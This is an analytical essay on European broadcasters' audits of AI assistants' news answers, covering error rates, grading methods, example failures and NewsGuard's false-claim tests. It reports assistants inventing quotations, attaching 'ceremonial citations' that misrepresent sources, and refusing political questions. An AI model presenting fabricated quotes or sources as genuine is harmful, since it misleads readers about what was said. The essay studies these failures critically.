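Leaving quotations aside, journalists rated 1,364 of the 2,709 answers (50%) as completely accurate. They found minor inaccuracies in 840 (31%) and significant ones in 464 (17%), and couldn't tell whether the remaining 41 were accurate.

In 288 of the 464 answers with a significant inaccuracy, the journalist reported that the assistant had cited the broadcaster's own content but reproduced it inaccurately. These errors are failures of grounding, and better access to publishers' websites would not prevent them. They may be over-represented, however, because journalists can spot distortions of their own employer's reporting more easily than distortions of other outlets' work.

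Copilot did worst on context, probably because its answers were short. The Swedish broadcaster SVT pointed out that they were the shortest of the four assistants' and left little room to explain a complicated subject. Some of the journalists liked short answers, so a vendor could reasonably see Copilot's brevity as a trade-off.

The EBU's publicity described the main result less carefully than its study did. The full headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the rate of misrepresentation at 45%. DW, Germany's international broadcaster and a participant in the study, repeated the claim in *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). But an accurate answer that lacks a link or some background counts towards the 45% without misrepresenting anything. A better figure for misrepresentation is the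 study's finding that, of the answers that referred to a broadcaster's content as a source, 15% had a significant inaccuracy or misquotation in what they took from it.

### Gemini's effect on the total

Gemini had the fewest significant inaccuracies of the four assistants but the most sourcing problems. Excluding quotations, journalists found significant inaccuracies in 94 of its 675 answers, compared with 135 of ChatGPT's 678. They found significant sourcing issues in 483 of Gemini's answers, 160 of ChatGPT's, 104 of Copilot's and 101 of Perplexity's, so Gemini accounted for 57% of the total.

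Gemini's lead on accuracy disappears when significant faults in quotations count as inaccuracies, with all four assistants' inaccuracy rates then falling between 18% and 22%. Gemini misquoted people more often than the others did, with significant faults in 59 of the 290 answers that contained a quotation.

Missing links account for a large part of Gemini's sourcing result. About 280 of its answers (42%) had no link to a specific page, and each of these automatically counted as a significant sourcing issue. That leaves about 200 answers with significant sourcing issues, about half of the roughly 390 that did have such links.

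Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues falls from 45% to about 34%, and the rate for sourcing issues falls from 31% to 18%. The rate for accuracy issues rises slightly, from 17% to 18%. Gemini's handling of sources therefore raises the overall rate considerably, whereas accuracy issues were spread almost evenly across the assistants.

The study gave each assistant the same weight regardless of how many people used it, so neither 45% nor 34% is the rate a typical user would have encountered. A rate weighted by use would be close to that of the most popular product. On these questions, the rate was about 36% for ChatGPT and 76% for Gemini.

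### Which questions went wrong

The EBU also counted how often each question led to a significant issue, this time excluding sourcing issues. The table describes the questions that led to them most and least often.

| Highest rates | | Lowest rates | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
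| Reasons for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | Why two NASA astronauts were stranded in space | 16% |
| How Trump worked out his tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's avoidance of suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reasons for wanting Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is easing | 38% | Whether Türkiye is an EU member | 18% |

The EBU suggests that assistants struggle with fast-changing stories, complicated sequences of events, detailed information, and subjects that require separating facts from opinions. This fits most of the list. The answer to the earthquake question is a single number, but the death toll had kept rising for weeks, and articles with old figures were still online when the assistants answered two months later. The Greenland question fits less well, because it had one of the lowest rates even though it concerns a politician's motives, which are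 disputed and a matter of opinion.

Each question had at most 92 answers, so any of these percentages could be off by about ten points by chance. The order within each half of the table therefore means little, but the gap between the halves is far too large to be due to chance.

That gap also makes the 45% less precise. If the broadcasters had asked 2,709 unrelated questions, the margin of error would be about two percentage points in either direction. But they asked 30 questions about 90 times each, and answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the assistants have trouble finding the current death toll in one language, they will probably have trouble in the others too. Judging by the spread in the table, the true margin is at least twice as wide, or about four points, so a different set of 30 popular questions could easily have given 41% or 49%.

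Statistical margins also assume randomly chosen questions. The organisers chose theirs for popularity and coverage, which weighted the set towards international politics in the spring of 2025. At least four of the 30 questions name Donald Trump. The study provides very little evidence about sport, court cases, local news or business, and having more broadcasters ask the same questions would not have changed that. These limits matter little for the conclusion that a large minority of answers had a serious fault, but they do matter when interpreting a difference of a few points between the 45% and a figure from another test.

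### Differences between broadcasters and languages

Across the 23 sets of answers, the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%. The range was 8% to 40% for accuracy, 14% to 51% for sourcing, and 4% to 24% for context.

Chance can't explain this much variation. Each set had only about 120 answers, but if the true rate had been 45% everywhere, almost all sets would have fallen between 35% and 55%. Either the assistants performed better for some broadcasters than for others, or some broadcasters' journalists were stricter.

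The study can't show whether smaller languages fared worse, which the BBC had hoped to learn. Nine of the 14 languages had only one broadcaster each, so a poor result might have come from the language, the broadcaster's website or the people who did the grading. The EBU says it did not design the study to compare countries or languages.

Two broadcasters that worked in English got different results. DW reported significant issues in 53% of the answers it graded and accuracy problems in 29%. The BBC's figures, which include its local questions, were 37% and 25%. The difference in the rate of significant issues is larger than chance would normally produce, and language can't be the cause.

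The clearest difference between languages is in whether answers have links, which can be checked without a journalist's judgement by searching for "http". The EBU did this and found that answers in English were significantly more likely to have at least one link. It suggests that this may be because English dominates the text on which vendors train their models. Startbase's *"AI lies!"*, an opinion piece on a German website about start-ups, proposed two other explanations. A vendor might choose to show only sources in the user's own language, leaving fewer to show, or the assistant might write its search query in English and so find mainly English pages.

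The EBU also suggests that an answer may depend on where or in what language somebody asks. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer described Canada and Mexico as his main targets. When VRT in Belgium asked, Perplexity's answer named the European Union. Because the assistants were different and the prompts requested different broadcasters' articles, the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. It also isn't clear that either answer was wrong to put the reader's own region first.

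### The instruction to use the broadcaster's sources

Few people tell a chatbot which public broadcaster's articles to use, so the instruction may have produced faults that ordinary users would not see. The EBU accepts that this may have happened with Gemini, which made a wrong or unverifiable claim about its sources in 54% of its answers. Typically, it credited the broadcaster in a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. The EBU thinks Gemini may have followed the instruction only in how it worded its answers.

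Other faults were very unlikely to have arisen without the instruction. Assistants sometimes wrongly told users that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject, and they would have had little reason to mention the broadcaster if the prompt had not. Perplexity listed nine VRT articles under its answer about the Gulf of America, most of them on unrelated subjects, possibly because VRT had asked for its own articles.

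The prompt wording also varied between broadcasters. The recommended version was "Use [broadcaster] sources where possible", but Radio France and the Belgian broadcaster RTBF left out "where possible". An assistant that follows the shorter prompt literally can't use other sources, even when the broadcaster has nothing suitable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the station's comedy segments as though it were a news report. The stricter wording may have made Gemini more likely to choose that source, though it doesn't excuse treating satire as fact.

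In the study's defence, all four assistants received the instruction and only Gemini reacted like this. The others each made false or uncheckable claims about their sources in at most 4% of answers. The EBU toolkit published with the study fairly lists excessive sensitivity to a prompt's wording as a fault in itself, since a user who asks for a particular source and is wrongly told that the answer comes from it has been misled. The instruction may also have improved some answers by directing assistants to professional journalism when they might otherwise have used forums or company websites.

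The published figures limit how much the instruction could have mattered. Even if Gemini would have made no false claims about sources without it, the 42% of its answers that had no links would still have counted as significant sourcing issues, unless the instruction also made Gemini leave out links. Gemini's rate would then still have been well above ChatGPT's 24%. For the other three assistants, the instruction can't explain much of the 34%, because they so rarely made this kind of false claim. Asking the same 30 questions with and without the instruction would be a much better test, but the EBU reports no such comparison.

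### Free versions

Startbase objected that the study tested free products, which don't always search the web, and then criticized them for being out of date. Vendors leave some functions out of free versions because they are expensive to run, and a model that answers from its training can't trace a fact to its source. Startbase considered the problems in the study to be users' mistakes rather than a defect in the technology.

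This is probably how some of the errors arose, but users aren't to blame for them. The assistants rarely warned that an answer might be months out of date, and a reader who asks who the pope is can't be expected to know whether the software ran a search. The BBC's first study used three paid products and found an even higher rate of significant issues, which suggests that paying would not have solved the problem. However, the free versions in the second study were newer, so comparing the two studies can't show how much difference payment makes.

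The article's criticism of the press coverage is stronger. It quotes summaries of the result such as "AI lies" and says that its author could find no German-language report that questioned the study's design. The outlets it names include ZDF and ARD's news programme *Tagesschau*. ARD and ZDF both took part in the study, so German audiences were hearing about it partly from organisations that had carried it out.

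### Publishers as judges

All of the journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for the public's attention, and the leaders of those organisations used the results to make demands. On DW's corporate website, its director general called for regulation and for creators to receive a fair share of the returns from their work. Startbase quoted ARD's chairman, Florian Hager, as saying that the study supported ARD's position and that he wanted agreements with the platforms on regulated access to its content. In July 2026, when the answers were more than a year old, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45%, 31% and 20% figures in reporting the EBU's demands at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

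The journalists weren't told which assistant had written each answer, so a journalist who disliked Google could not easily mark Gemini down. They could still have recognised some assistants by their habits, such as Copilot's short answers and Perplexity's long lists of links.

Hiding the names could not remove bias from a general dislike of AI assistants, because the journalists knew that software had written every answer. If the organisers had mixed in some answers by human journalists, in the same format, they could have seen whether the graders were harsher on machines than on people, and they would have had a baseline. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make errors of the kind it studied and argues that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. But nobody has measured how often news articles graded under the same rules would receive a "significant issue"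 for context or for mixing opinion with fact, though the rate is certainly not zero.

A hostile grader could have skewed the grades for context and editorialisation much more easily than those for sourcing, because a link either exists or doesn't. SVT's journalists objected to an answer that falsely listed SVT among Orbán's critics. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's describing some climate measures as "positive", a complaint that rests on a standard of neutrality many newspapers do not apply to themselves. Editorialisation has only a small effect on the total, though. Sourcing problems alone affected 31% of answers, so the overall rate would have been at least that high even if nobody had graded context, opinion or tone.

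The broadcasters' interests are a reason to want an independent check of the grades, but the study's design made one hard to get. A team at the same broadcaster reviewed each journalist's grades, and the EBU says each participant was responsible for the quality of its own data.

### Agreement between graders

The EBU's report does not say how often two people grading the same answers separately would agree, which is a standard test of a grading scheme. It says that the organisers worked hard to make every broadcaster apply the scale in the same way, and that remaining differences in interpretation probably explain part of the variation between broadcasters, but it does not say how much.

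Work in other settings suggests that agreement depends heavily on what graders have to judge. *NewsBench* (2026), a project on evaluating AI news reporting, asked independent experts to apply two written standards for the quality of sources. It measured their agreement with alpha, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The experts reached 0.83 on the general standard for sources and 0.69 on the one about state-controlled sources. Clear instructions helped, as agreement on the general standard rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on one set of examples after the researchers revised their guidelines. Journalists with the EBU's detailed briefing might therefore have agreed fairly well about sourcing, the most common problem in the study.

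Judging how serious a fault is seems to be harder. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of research papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was, on a three-level scale. The subject is very different from news, but the two tasks resemble the two steps in the EBU's grading. A journalist first had to decide whether an answer contained an error and then whether the error could materially mislead a reader. The 45% figure depends on both steps.

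If graders disagreed at random, with some too strict and others too lenient, much of the effect on a single criterion would cancel out. Less of it would cancel out in the overall figure, because a significant issue on any one criterion is enough to put an answer in the 45%. Suppose that, on each of six criteria, a journalist wrongly marks 3% of faultless answers as having a significant issue, and that these mistakes are independent. About 17% of the faultless answers would then be marked as having at least one significant issue. The project teams' review, described in an appendix, is an important part of the study because it should have caught many mistakes of this kind.

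With little extra work, the broadcasters could have measured how closely their journalists agreed on grades. ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF all asked the same questions in German, and each had about 120 answers to grade. If they had exchanged 40 of those answers, with the original grades removed, the results would have shown how much of the range from 26% to 67% came from differences in the assistants' answers and how much from differences in the journalists' grading.

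## What the wrong answers looked like

A missing link and a false statement about the law can each put an answer into the EBU's 45%, so the percentage doesn't show what readers saw. The EBU and the BBC published dozens of individual answers, which often contain clues to the step that failed, though any diagnosis based on them is an inference. If the cited page has the right fact and the answer has a wrong one, the search worked and the system probably introduced the error when it wrote the answer. If the answer repeats an outdated page, the system chose the wrong page. An answer without sources gives almost no clues.

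### Outdated facts

Copilot's answer about a bird flu vaccine trial cited a BBC article from 2006, a clearly bad choice of source. News articles describe events as they stand on the day of publication, so a model that repeats one word for word nineteen years later can make a false statement. The BBC journalist who graded the answer noted that the whole section presented a two-decade-old view of the virus as current.

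Copilot made the same kind of mistake when CBC asked what NATO does. It answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was still outside it. The answer matched the CBC article it cited, but that article was from 2023, before Sweden joined in 2024.

Other outdated answers are harder to trace, because the models may have answered from their training data or the search may have returned old pages. In June 2025, when the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result instead of the result from the month before. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he left office. In the BBC's earlier test, as Owen reported, ChatGPT listed Ismail Haniyeh as a Hamas leader five months after his assassination.

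One error probably came from the model's training rather than its search. When Radio France asked whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, Gemini treated his re-election in 2024 as something that might still happen, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information.

Newer products still make such mistakes. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested five chatbots in the summer of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

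### Unfaithful summaries

Gemini wrongly listed fentanyl among the goods subject to tariffs. It cited the right White House page, so the error almost certainly arose when the model summarized that page.

An answer can mislead just as badly by leaving out a number. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, which is 11%. According to the source it cited, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. Both numbers in the answer were correct, but they would have led a reader to nearly the opposite conclusion from the one the source supported.

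ChatGPT put events in the wrong order in an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. According to the answer, the police reopened the investigation after he was exonerated, but the BBC article it cited dated the new investigation to the time of the appeal. The BBC's journalist considered the error unfair to the police and expected that it would have led to a complaint if the BBC had published it.

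Some complaints are less convincing. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". RTVE considered the difference very relevant, but many readers would accept "experience" as a fair paraphrase.

Outsiders can occasionally reconstruct an error completely. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and Gemini's answer on 4 August was 12,210. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers found that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, but did not subtract those of 1 August. The source figures and the arithmetic were correct, so improving Gemini's search or arithmetic would not have prevented the error.

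### Altered and invented quotations

Journalists checked 1,053 answers that contained quotations and found significant faults in the quotations in 12% of them and minor faults in another 28%, according to the EBU's appendix. They judged the quotations accurate in only 55% of the answers overall and 34% of Gemini's.

When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer contained three faulty quotations. Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, had spoken of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The other two quotations, one credited to the union and one to Birmingham City Council, did not appear in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else.

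The altered quotation keeps the figure but replaces most of the other words with near-synonyms. The model probably had the right passage, paraphrased it, as it does most source text, and put quotation marks around the result. The invented quotations are harder to explain. They resemble what unions and councils usually say during a strike, and a language model can easily produce such text without a source.

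Some misquotations may come from journalists' paraphrases. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the tariffs a "stupid trade war". His actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought the assistant had probably turned their summary into a quotation.

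Assistants can also attribute accurate quotes to the wrong person. In an answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, the economy minister, so this error also seems to have arisen when ChatGPT wrote the answer.

Vendors could catch many altered and invented quotations by having software search the retrieved pages for the quoted words. All three Birmingham quotations would have failed this test. The test would not catch quotations attributed to the wrong speaker, and quotations translated from another language would need a different check.

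### Opinion and satire presented as fact

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment. It repeated a lewd joke about Musk's right arm without identifying the source as comedy. It also misquoted the segment, and the accompanying link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of this information.

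The error probably began when the search returned satire. A comedy sketch about Musk's gesture matches the question's words as well as a news report does, and a transcript lacks the tone of voice that would show it was a joke. The model could still have identified the satire from the title, which is a fairly strong hint. Perplexity made a similar mistake for the Dutch broadcaster NOS, citing the satirical website De Speld in its answer to the same question.

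When assistants reported genuine opinions, the usual error was to repeat the claim without saying who had made it. Copilot's answer to Czech Radio stated as fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. In an answer to Radio-Canada, Copilot gave the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as though nobody disputed it, although several economists had. The published answers don't show why the speakers were left out. The model may have dropped them to save space, or the software may have split the article so that the name and the claim ended up in different pieces.

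Assistants also make the opposite mistake of treating a settled question as open. Press Gazette reported that in the BBC's first test, Gemini's answer left it to each individual to decide whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent or guilty, although a court had convicted her. This seems to reflect a habit of staying neutral on sensitive subjects more than a misreading of a source.

### Fabricated links and "ceremonial citations"

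Journalists in the EBU's study judged only 42% of the answers to be free of any sourcing issue. The faults ranged from broken links to real articles that didn't support the sentences they were cited for.

The EBU names Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT as sources of fabricated links but doesn't give a total. One of ChatGPT's answers to CBC linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official EU policy of that name exists, so the link misled readers about both the EU and the source. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) had already described references that looked realistic but did not exist. Fabricated links probably arise when the model writes the address itself, as Grok 3 may often have done in the Tow Center's test. A vendor can catch most of them by checking that each link opens.

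Some real links were almost as useless as made-up ones. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Copilot about bird flu, the answer's only source was a Bing search. When the BBC asked Gemini why Trump wanted to buy Greenland, the answer cited a shared Gemini conversation.

Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked about China's exports, ChatGPT gave many precise figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. One source was behind a paywall, so most readers could not have discovered this. Perplexity's answer to the German broadcaster ARD cited an article from ARD's news programme *Tagesschau* as describing Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the article contained no such description.

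The model may have written such sentences from its training, and the software may then have attached a page on the same subject. Or the model may have combined several passages and credited the wrong one. An experiment with newer models supports the second explanation. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports with links, then checked each cited claim against its source. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the sources were on topic, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 searches and other tool calls instead of two, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. They suggest that too much material overloads the models.

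These figures come from long research reports, so they aren't error rates for news answers. An AI model did most of the judging, and a link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, which may have made the results look worse. But the figures show that checking whether links work is a poor way to find out whether they support the text.

### Long source lists

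Perplexity's answer to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the Myanmar earthquake ended with 19 links, but the text referred to only three of them. Its answer to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne about Zelensky's clothes came with an article on a Ukrainian band's Eurovision costumes. The most likely explanation is that Perplexity's software displays pages the search returned, whether or not the model used them.

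A long list of sources makes an answer look well researched but also makes it harder to check. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) objects to short lists, because publishers whose pages the assistant visited but did not cite receive no credit. It analysed about 14,000 answers to ordinary users' questions from March and April 2025 and found that Perplexity's models typically visited ten relevant pages and cited five. Listing every page would resolve this objection but worsen the problem NRK raised, unless the assistant separated the pages it had relied on from the rest.

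### Gemini's missing sources

In the EBU's study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% made wrong or unverifiable claims about their sources. These groups overlap because an answer that credits a broadcaster and has no links belongs in both.

Gemini's answers may lack links to sources because it didn't search, or because it searched but didn't link to what it found. The logs that Strauss and colleagues analysed give a rough estimate of how often each happened. Of 2,394 Gemini answers, 817 involved no visit to a website, and 2,198 had no link in the text to a page in the search log. About 1,380 answers therefore came after a search but had no such link. They make up 88% of the answers for which Gemini searched, and most of the answers without a link.

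The comparison with the EBU's results is loose, because the logs came from versions of Gemini for software developers, which may display sources differently from the free app, and most of the questions were not about news. The logs are useful mainly because few of these users can have asked for a particular broadcaster's articles, so an instruction like the EBU's can't explain most of the missing links.

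### One answer in detail

On 3 June 2025, CBC asked Gemini to use CBC News sources where possible and explain how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. The answer began with the statement that nobody had definitively identified the cause of every fire, then turned to climate change. The EBU published its opening and summary with four faults marked.

| Part of the answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| Credits "CBC News reports" with the point that climate change contributed to the fires | The link leads to NPR, the American public broadcaster |
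| Introduces a list of factors "according to CBC News" | None of the five sources is from CBC |
| Ends with the statement that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of human-caused climate change | No link supports this, and it presents a view as CBC's own |
| Lists five sources | The user asked for CBC's articles, and the answer credits CBC three times, but the list has none |

CBC's journalists could find these statements only in its interviews with experts. A reader would therefore have mistaken the experts' views for CBC's own position.

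Four of the five links end with code that makes a browser jump to a particular passage. A model is unlikely to have invented such links, so the software probably took them from pages it had retrieved. The name "CBC News" probably came from the prompt. If so, the software produced the text and the links in separate steps and didn't check that they agreed.

None of the four marks is for a false statement about the fires. A fact-checker who checked only whether climate change had made the fires more likely could have passed the answer.

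### The time needed to check an answer

The Los Angeles answer suggests why the EBU's journalists could need several hours to check a single answer. Following five links takes a few minutes, but confirming that CBC had never made a statement requires searching its coverage.

Readers also could not always trace a claim back to its evidence. Gemini's answer about Musk took one claim from a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. In another case, ChatGPT linked to articles that did not exist, and RTP's journalists needed their own online team to confirm this.

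The assistants' design doesn't encourage readers to check sources. Sweden's SVT observed that all four let users check them but none displays them prominently.

### Seven groups of failures

The BBC and the EBU classified the faults for use by developers and newsrooms. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) divides them into seven groups containing 38 types in total, 14 of which concern sourcing. One answer can have several types of fault.

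| Group | Types | Example | Would checking the facts alone find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | Perplexity's answer described surrogacy as illegal in Czechia, where the law doesn't regulate it | Yes |
| Direct quotations | 4 | The Birmingham quotations | Only by comparing the exact words |
| Context | 3 | Copilot's answer about recovering the yacht *Bayesian* left out a diver's death | Usually not |
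| Opinion and fact | 2 | Copilot's answer gave the White House's account of its tariffs as fact | Sometimes |
| Editorialisation | 1 | ChatGPT's answer called Trump's tariff methods "simplistic" and credited RTBF | No |
| Sourcing | 14 | Perplexity's answer credited news agency reports to RTBF | Usually not |
| Operational issues | 6 | Perplexity answered a Ukrainian question in Bulgarian | No |

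The last group covers general behaviour, such as refusals, tone and ethics. In one answer, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case. Norwegian media had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age, so identifying the victim correctly was harmful.

In the EBU's audit, 45% of answers had a significant issue, and more than half of those had no significant inaccuracy or misquotation, so a check of facts alone would probably have missed them. Many of these only lacked a link, but the group also includes answers like the one on climate change and extreme weather, if the journalist marked the missing figure only as a lack of context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness in more recent audits, where chatbots could get facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories through poor context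 and judgement.

### What individual cases can prove

A single documented case proves that a product made a certain kind of mistake at least once, but it can't show how common the mistake is. If the cited page was correct, the case is also good evidence that the search was not at fault. Yezza and colleagues chose their examples as illustrations, and an invented quotation is more memorable than an answer with no links, even though missing links were far more common in Gemini's answers.

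The errors found also depend on the questions asked. In a separate trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months by asking chatbots about false claims circulating online. In one case, Gemini correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor, but then made a false claim about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence. People who have just seen a rumour may well ask such questions, but most news questions don't start from a rumour, so the trial doesn't measure how often chatbots make mistakes in general.

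Audits can also misreport individual examples. The EBU's study and its toolkit both criticise an answer RTVE received about Trump's trade war, quoting the same sentence. The study attributes the answer to ChatGPT and the toolkit to Perplexity, so at least one has probably named the wrong assistant.

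## Repeat tests and whether the error rates have fallen

The BBC appears to be the only organisation that has graded the same four assistants twice using much the same method. Its journalists judged 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025, when the BBC took part in the EBU study. The EBU reported that the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%.

| Significant issue with | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Fall in percentage points |
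|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 51% | 37% | 14, give or take 8 |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6, give or take 7 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9, give or take 6 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 9, give or take 4 |

The margins, calculated from the published percentages, assume that each answer was independent of the others. But each question went to four assistants, and when one got it wrong, the others probably often did too. Allowing for this might widen the first margin to about ten points. Even then, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point fall, though the true fall could be as small as four points. The fall in accuracy issues could be due to chance alone.

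Gemini improved most on accuracy, where its rate of significant issues fell from 46% to 25%, and on context, where it fell from 36% to 5%. Copilot also became more accurate, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. All four ended between 20% and 29% on accuracy. Their order within that range means little, because the 2025 test covered only about 60 answers from each.

Copilot's sourcing error rate fell from 27% to 10%, and ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fell to 15% or less. Gemini's hardly changed and was 47% in 2025. This is odd because the number of answers in the BBC's data with no link to a specific page fell from 25, mostly Gemini's, in December 2024 to one six months later. Unless the BBC treated missing links differently in its earlier study, Gemini had started to supply links but made more sourcing errors of other kinds. A likely one is crediting the BBC with claims from elsewhere, since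 Gemini did this to so many broadcasters.

The BBC also changed which versions it tested, using paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free versions in 2025. If paid versions give better answers, this change should have raised the error rate, and the real improvement would be larger than 14 points. The BBC used the standard version of Gemini both times, so Gemini's gains in accuracy and context are the best evidence in the series that a product got better.

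The questions also changed, and probably became easier for the assistants. The BBC asked 100 questions in 2024 and about 60 in 2025, half of them from the list shared by all 22 broadcasters. That list had few stories that were still developing. Error rates varied so much between the EBU's 30 questions that a somewhat easier set could alone account for several percentage points of the fall.

The EBU also mentions small differences in method and definitions, and claims only that the comparison gives a sense of the direction of change. The answers to the BBC's questions probably improved in the first half of 2025, but nobody can say how much of the 14 points came from better software.

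### Fewer refusals

The assistants also refused questions less often. They refused 3% of the BBC's questions in December 2024 and 0.5% of all questions in the EBU study (17 of 3,113). Those two figures come from different groups of broadcasters, but refusals also fell in the BBC's own data, from 13 to one.

Gemini gave 12 of the BBC's 13 refusals in 2024, so the decline in refusals is mostly a change in Gemini, and perhaps only in its rule about political topics. In the Tow Center's test of February 2025, Gemini was still turning down excerpts that seemed to be about politics.

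Fewer refusals can raise a measured error rate even if an assistant hasn't become worse. The BBC and the EBU left refusals out of their percentages, so a question that Gemini refused in 2024 could not count against it, but a poor answer to the same question in 2025 could count. The effect on the BBC's comparison is small because there were only 13 refusals. It matters far more in the figures from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites and tracks false claims online.

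### NewsGuard's tests of false claims

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of replies that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard linked the two changes, saying that chatbots that could now search the web had stopped refusing to answer and were repeating what they found, including Russian propaganda planted for them to find.

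NewsGuard's test differs from the broadcasters' at nearly every step. NewsGuard starts from claims it already knows to be false. The prompts come from its own database, which covers controversial topics and topics often targeted with malicious falsehoods, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in several ways, including a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a hostile prompt like one a propagandist might write. In its June 2024 audit, researchers prompted each of ten chatbots 57 times about 19 Russian stories, sometimes asking about a story and sometimes requesting an article on it, according to Futurism's *Top Chatbots are Parroting Russian Propaganda, Report Finds*. NewsGuard then classifies each reply as a debunk, a non-response or a repetition of the false claim.

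The test is useful for measuring how well a chatbot resists falsehoods, but a rate of 35% doesn't mean that a third of chatbots' answers about the news are false. Most people who ask about the news are not asking about a hoax, and very few want help spreading one, so the rate can't be compared with the EBU's 45%.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells its ratings and its data on false claims, and AI companies are among the obvious customers, so it benefits when people believe that chatbots are bad at spotting falsehoods. This is a reason to look closely at its choice of headline, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The other months' figures make the headline's "nearly doubles" look much less solid.

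| Month | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of replies that gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The June figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column and the debunk rates for the two Augusts are calculated from the other figures.

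If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead of August 2025, the rise would have been from 18% to 20%. The chatbots are very unlikely to have become so much worse in one month. NewsGuard tests a small set of claims that changes every month. In June 2025 each of 11 chatbots received only 30 prompts, several of them about the same claim, so one or two convincing hoaxes can change the overall rate substantially.

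The table also shows that the chatbots debunked 65% of claims in August 2025, up from 51% a year earlier. Both correct and false answers increased as refusals declined. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both false claims and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and for a hoax about an election it may be much worse.

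Among replies that gave an answer, the share that were false rose and fell without a clear trend. The evidence for a decline in refusals is much stronger, since the refusal rate fell at every step in the table and the BBC's data also indicate a decline.

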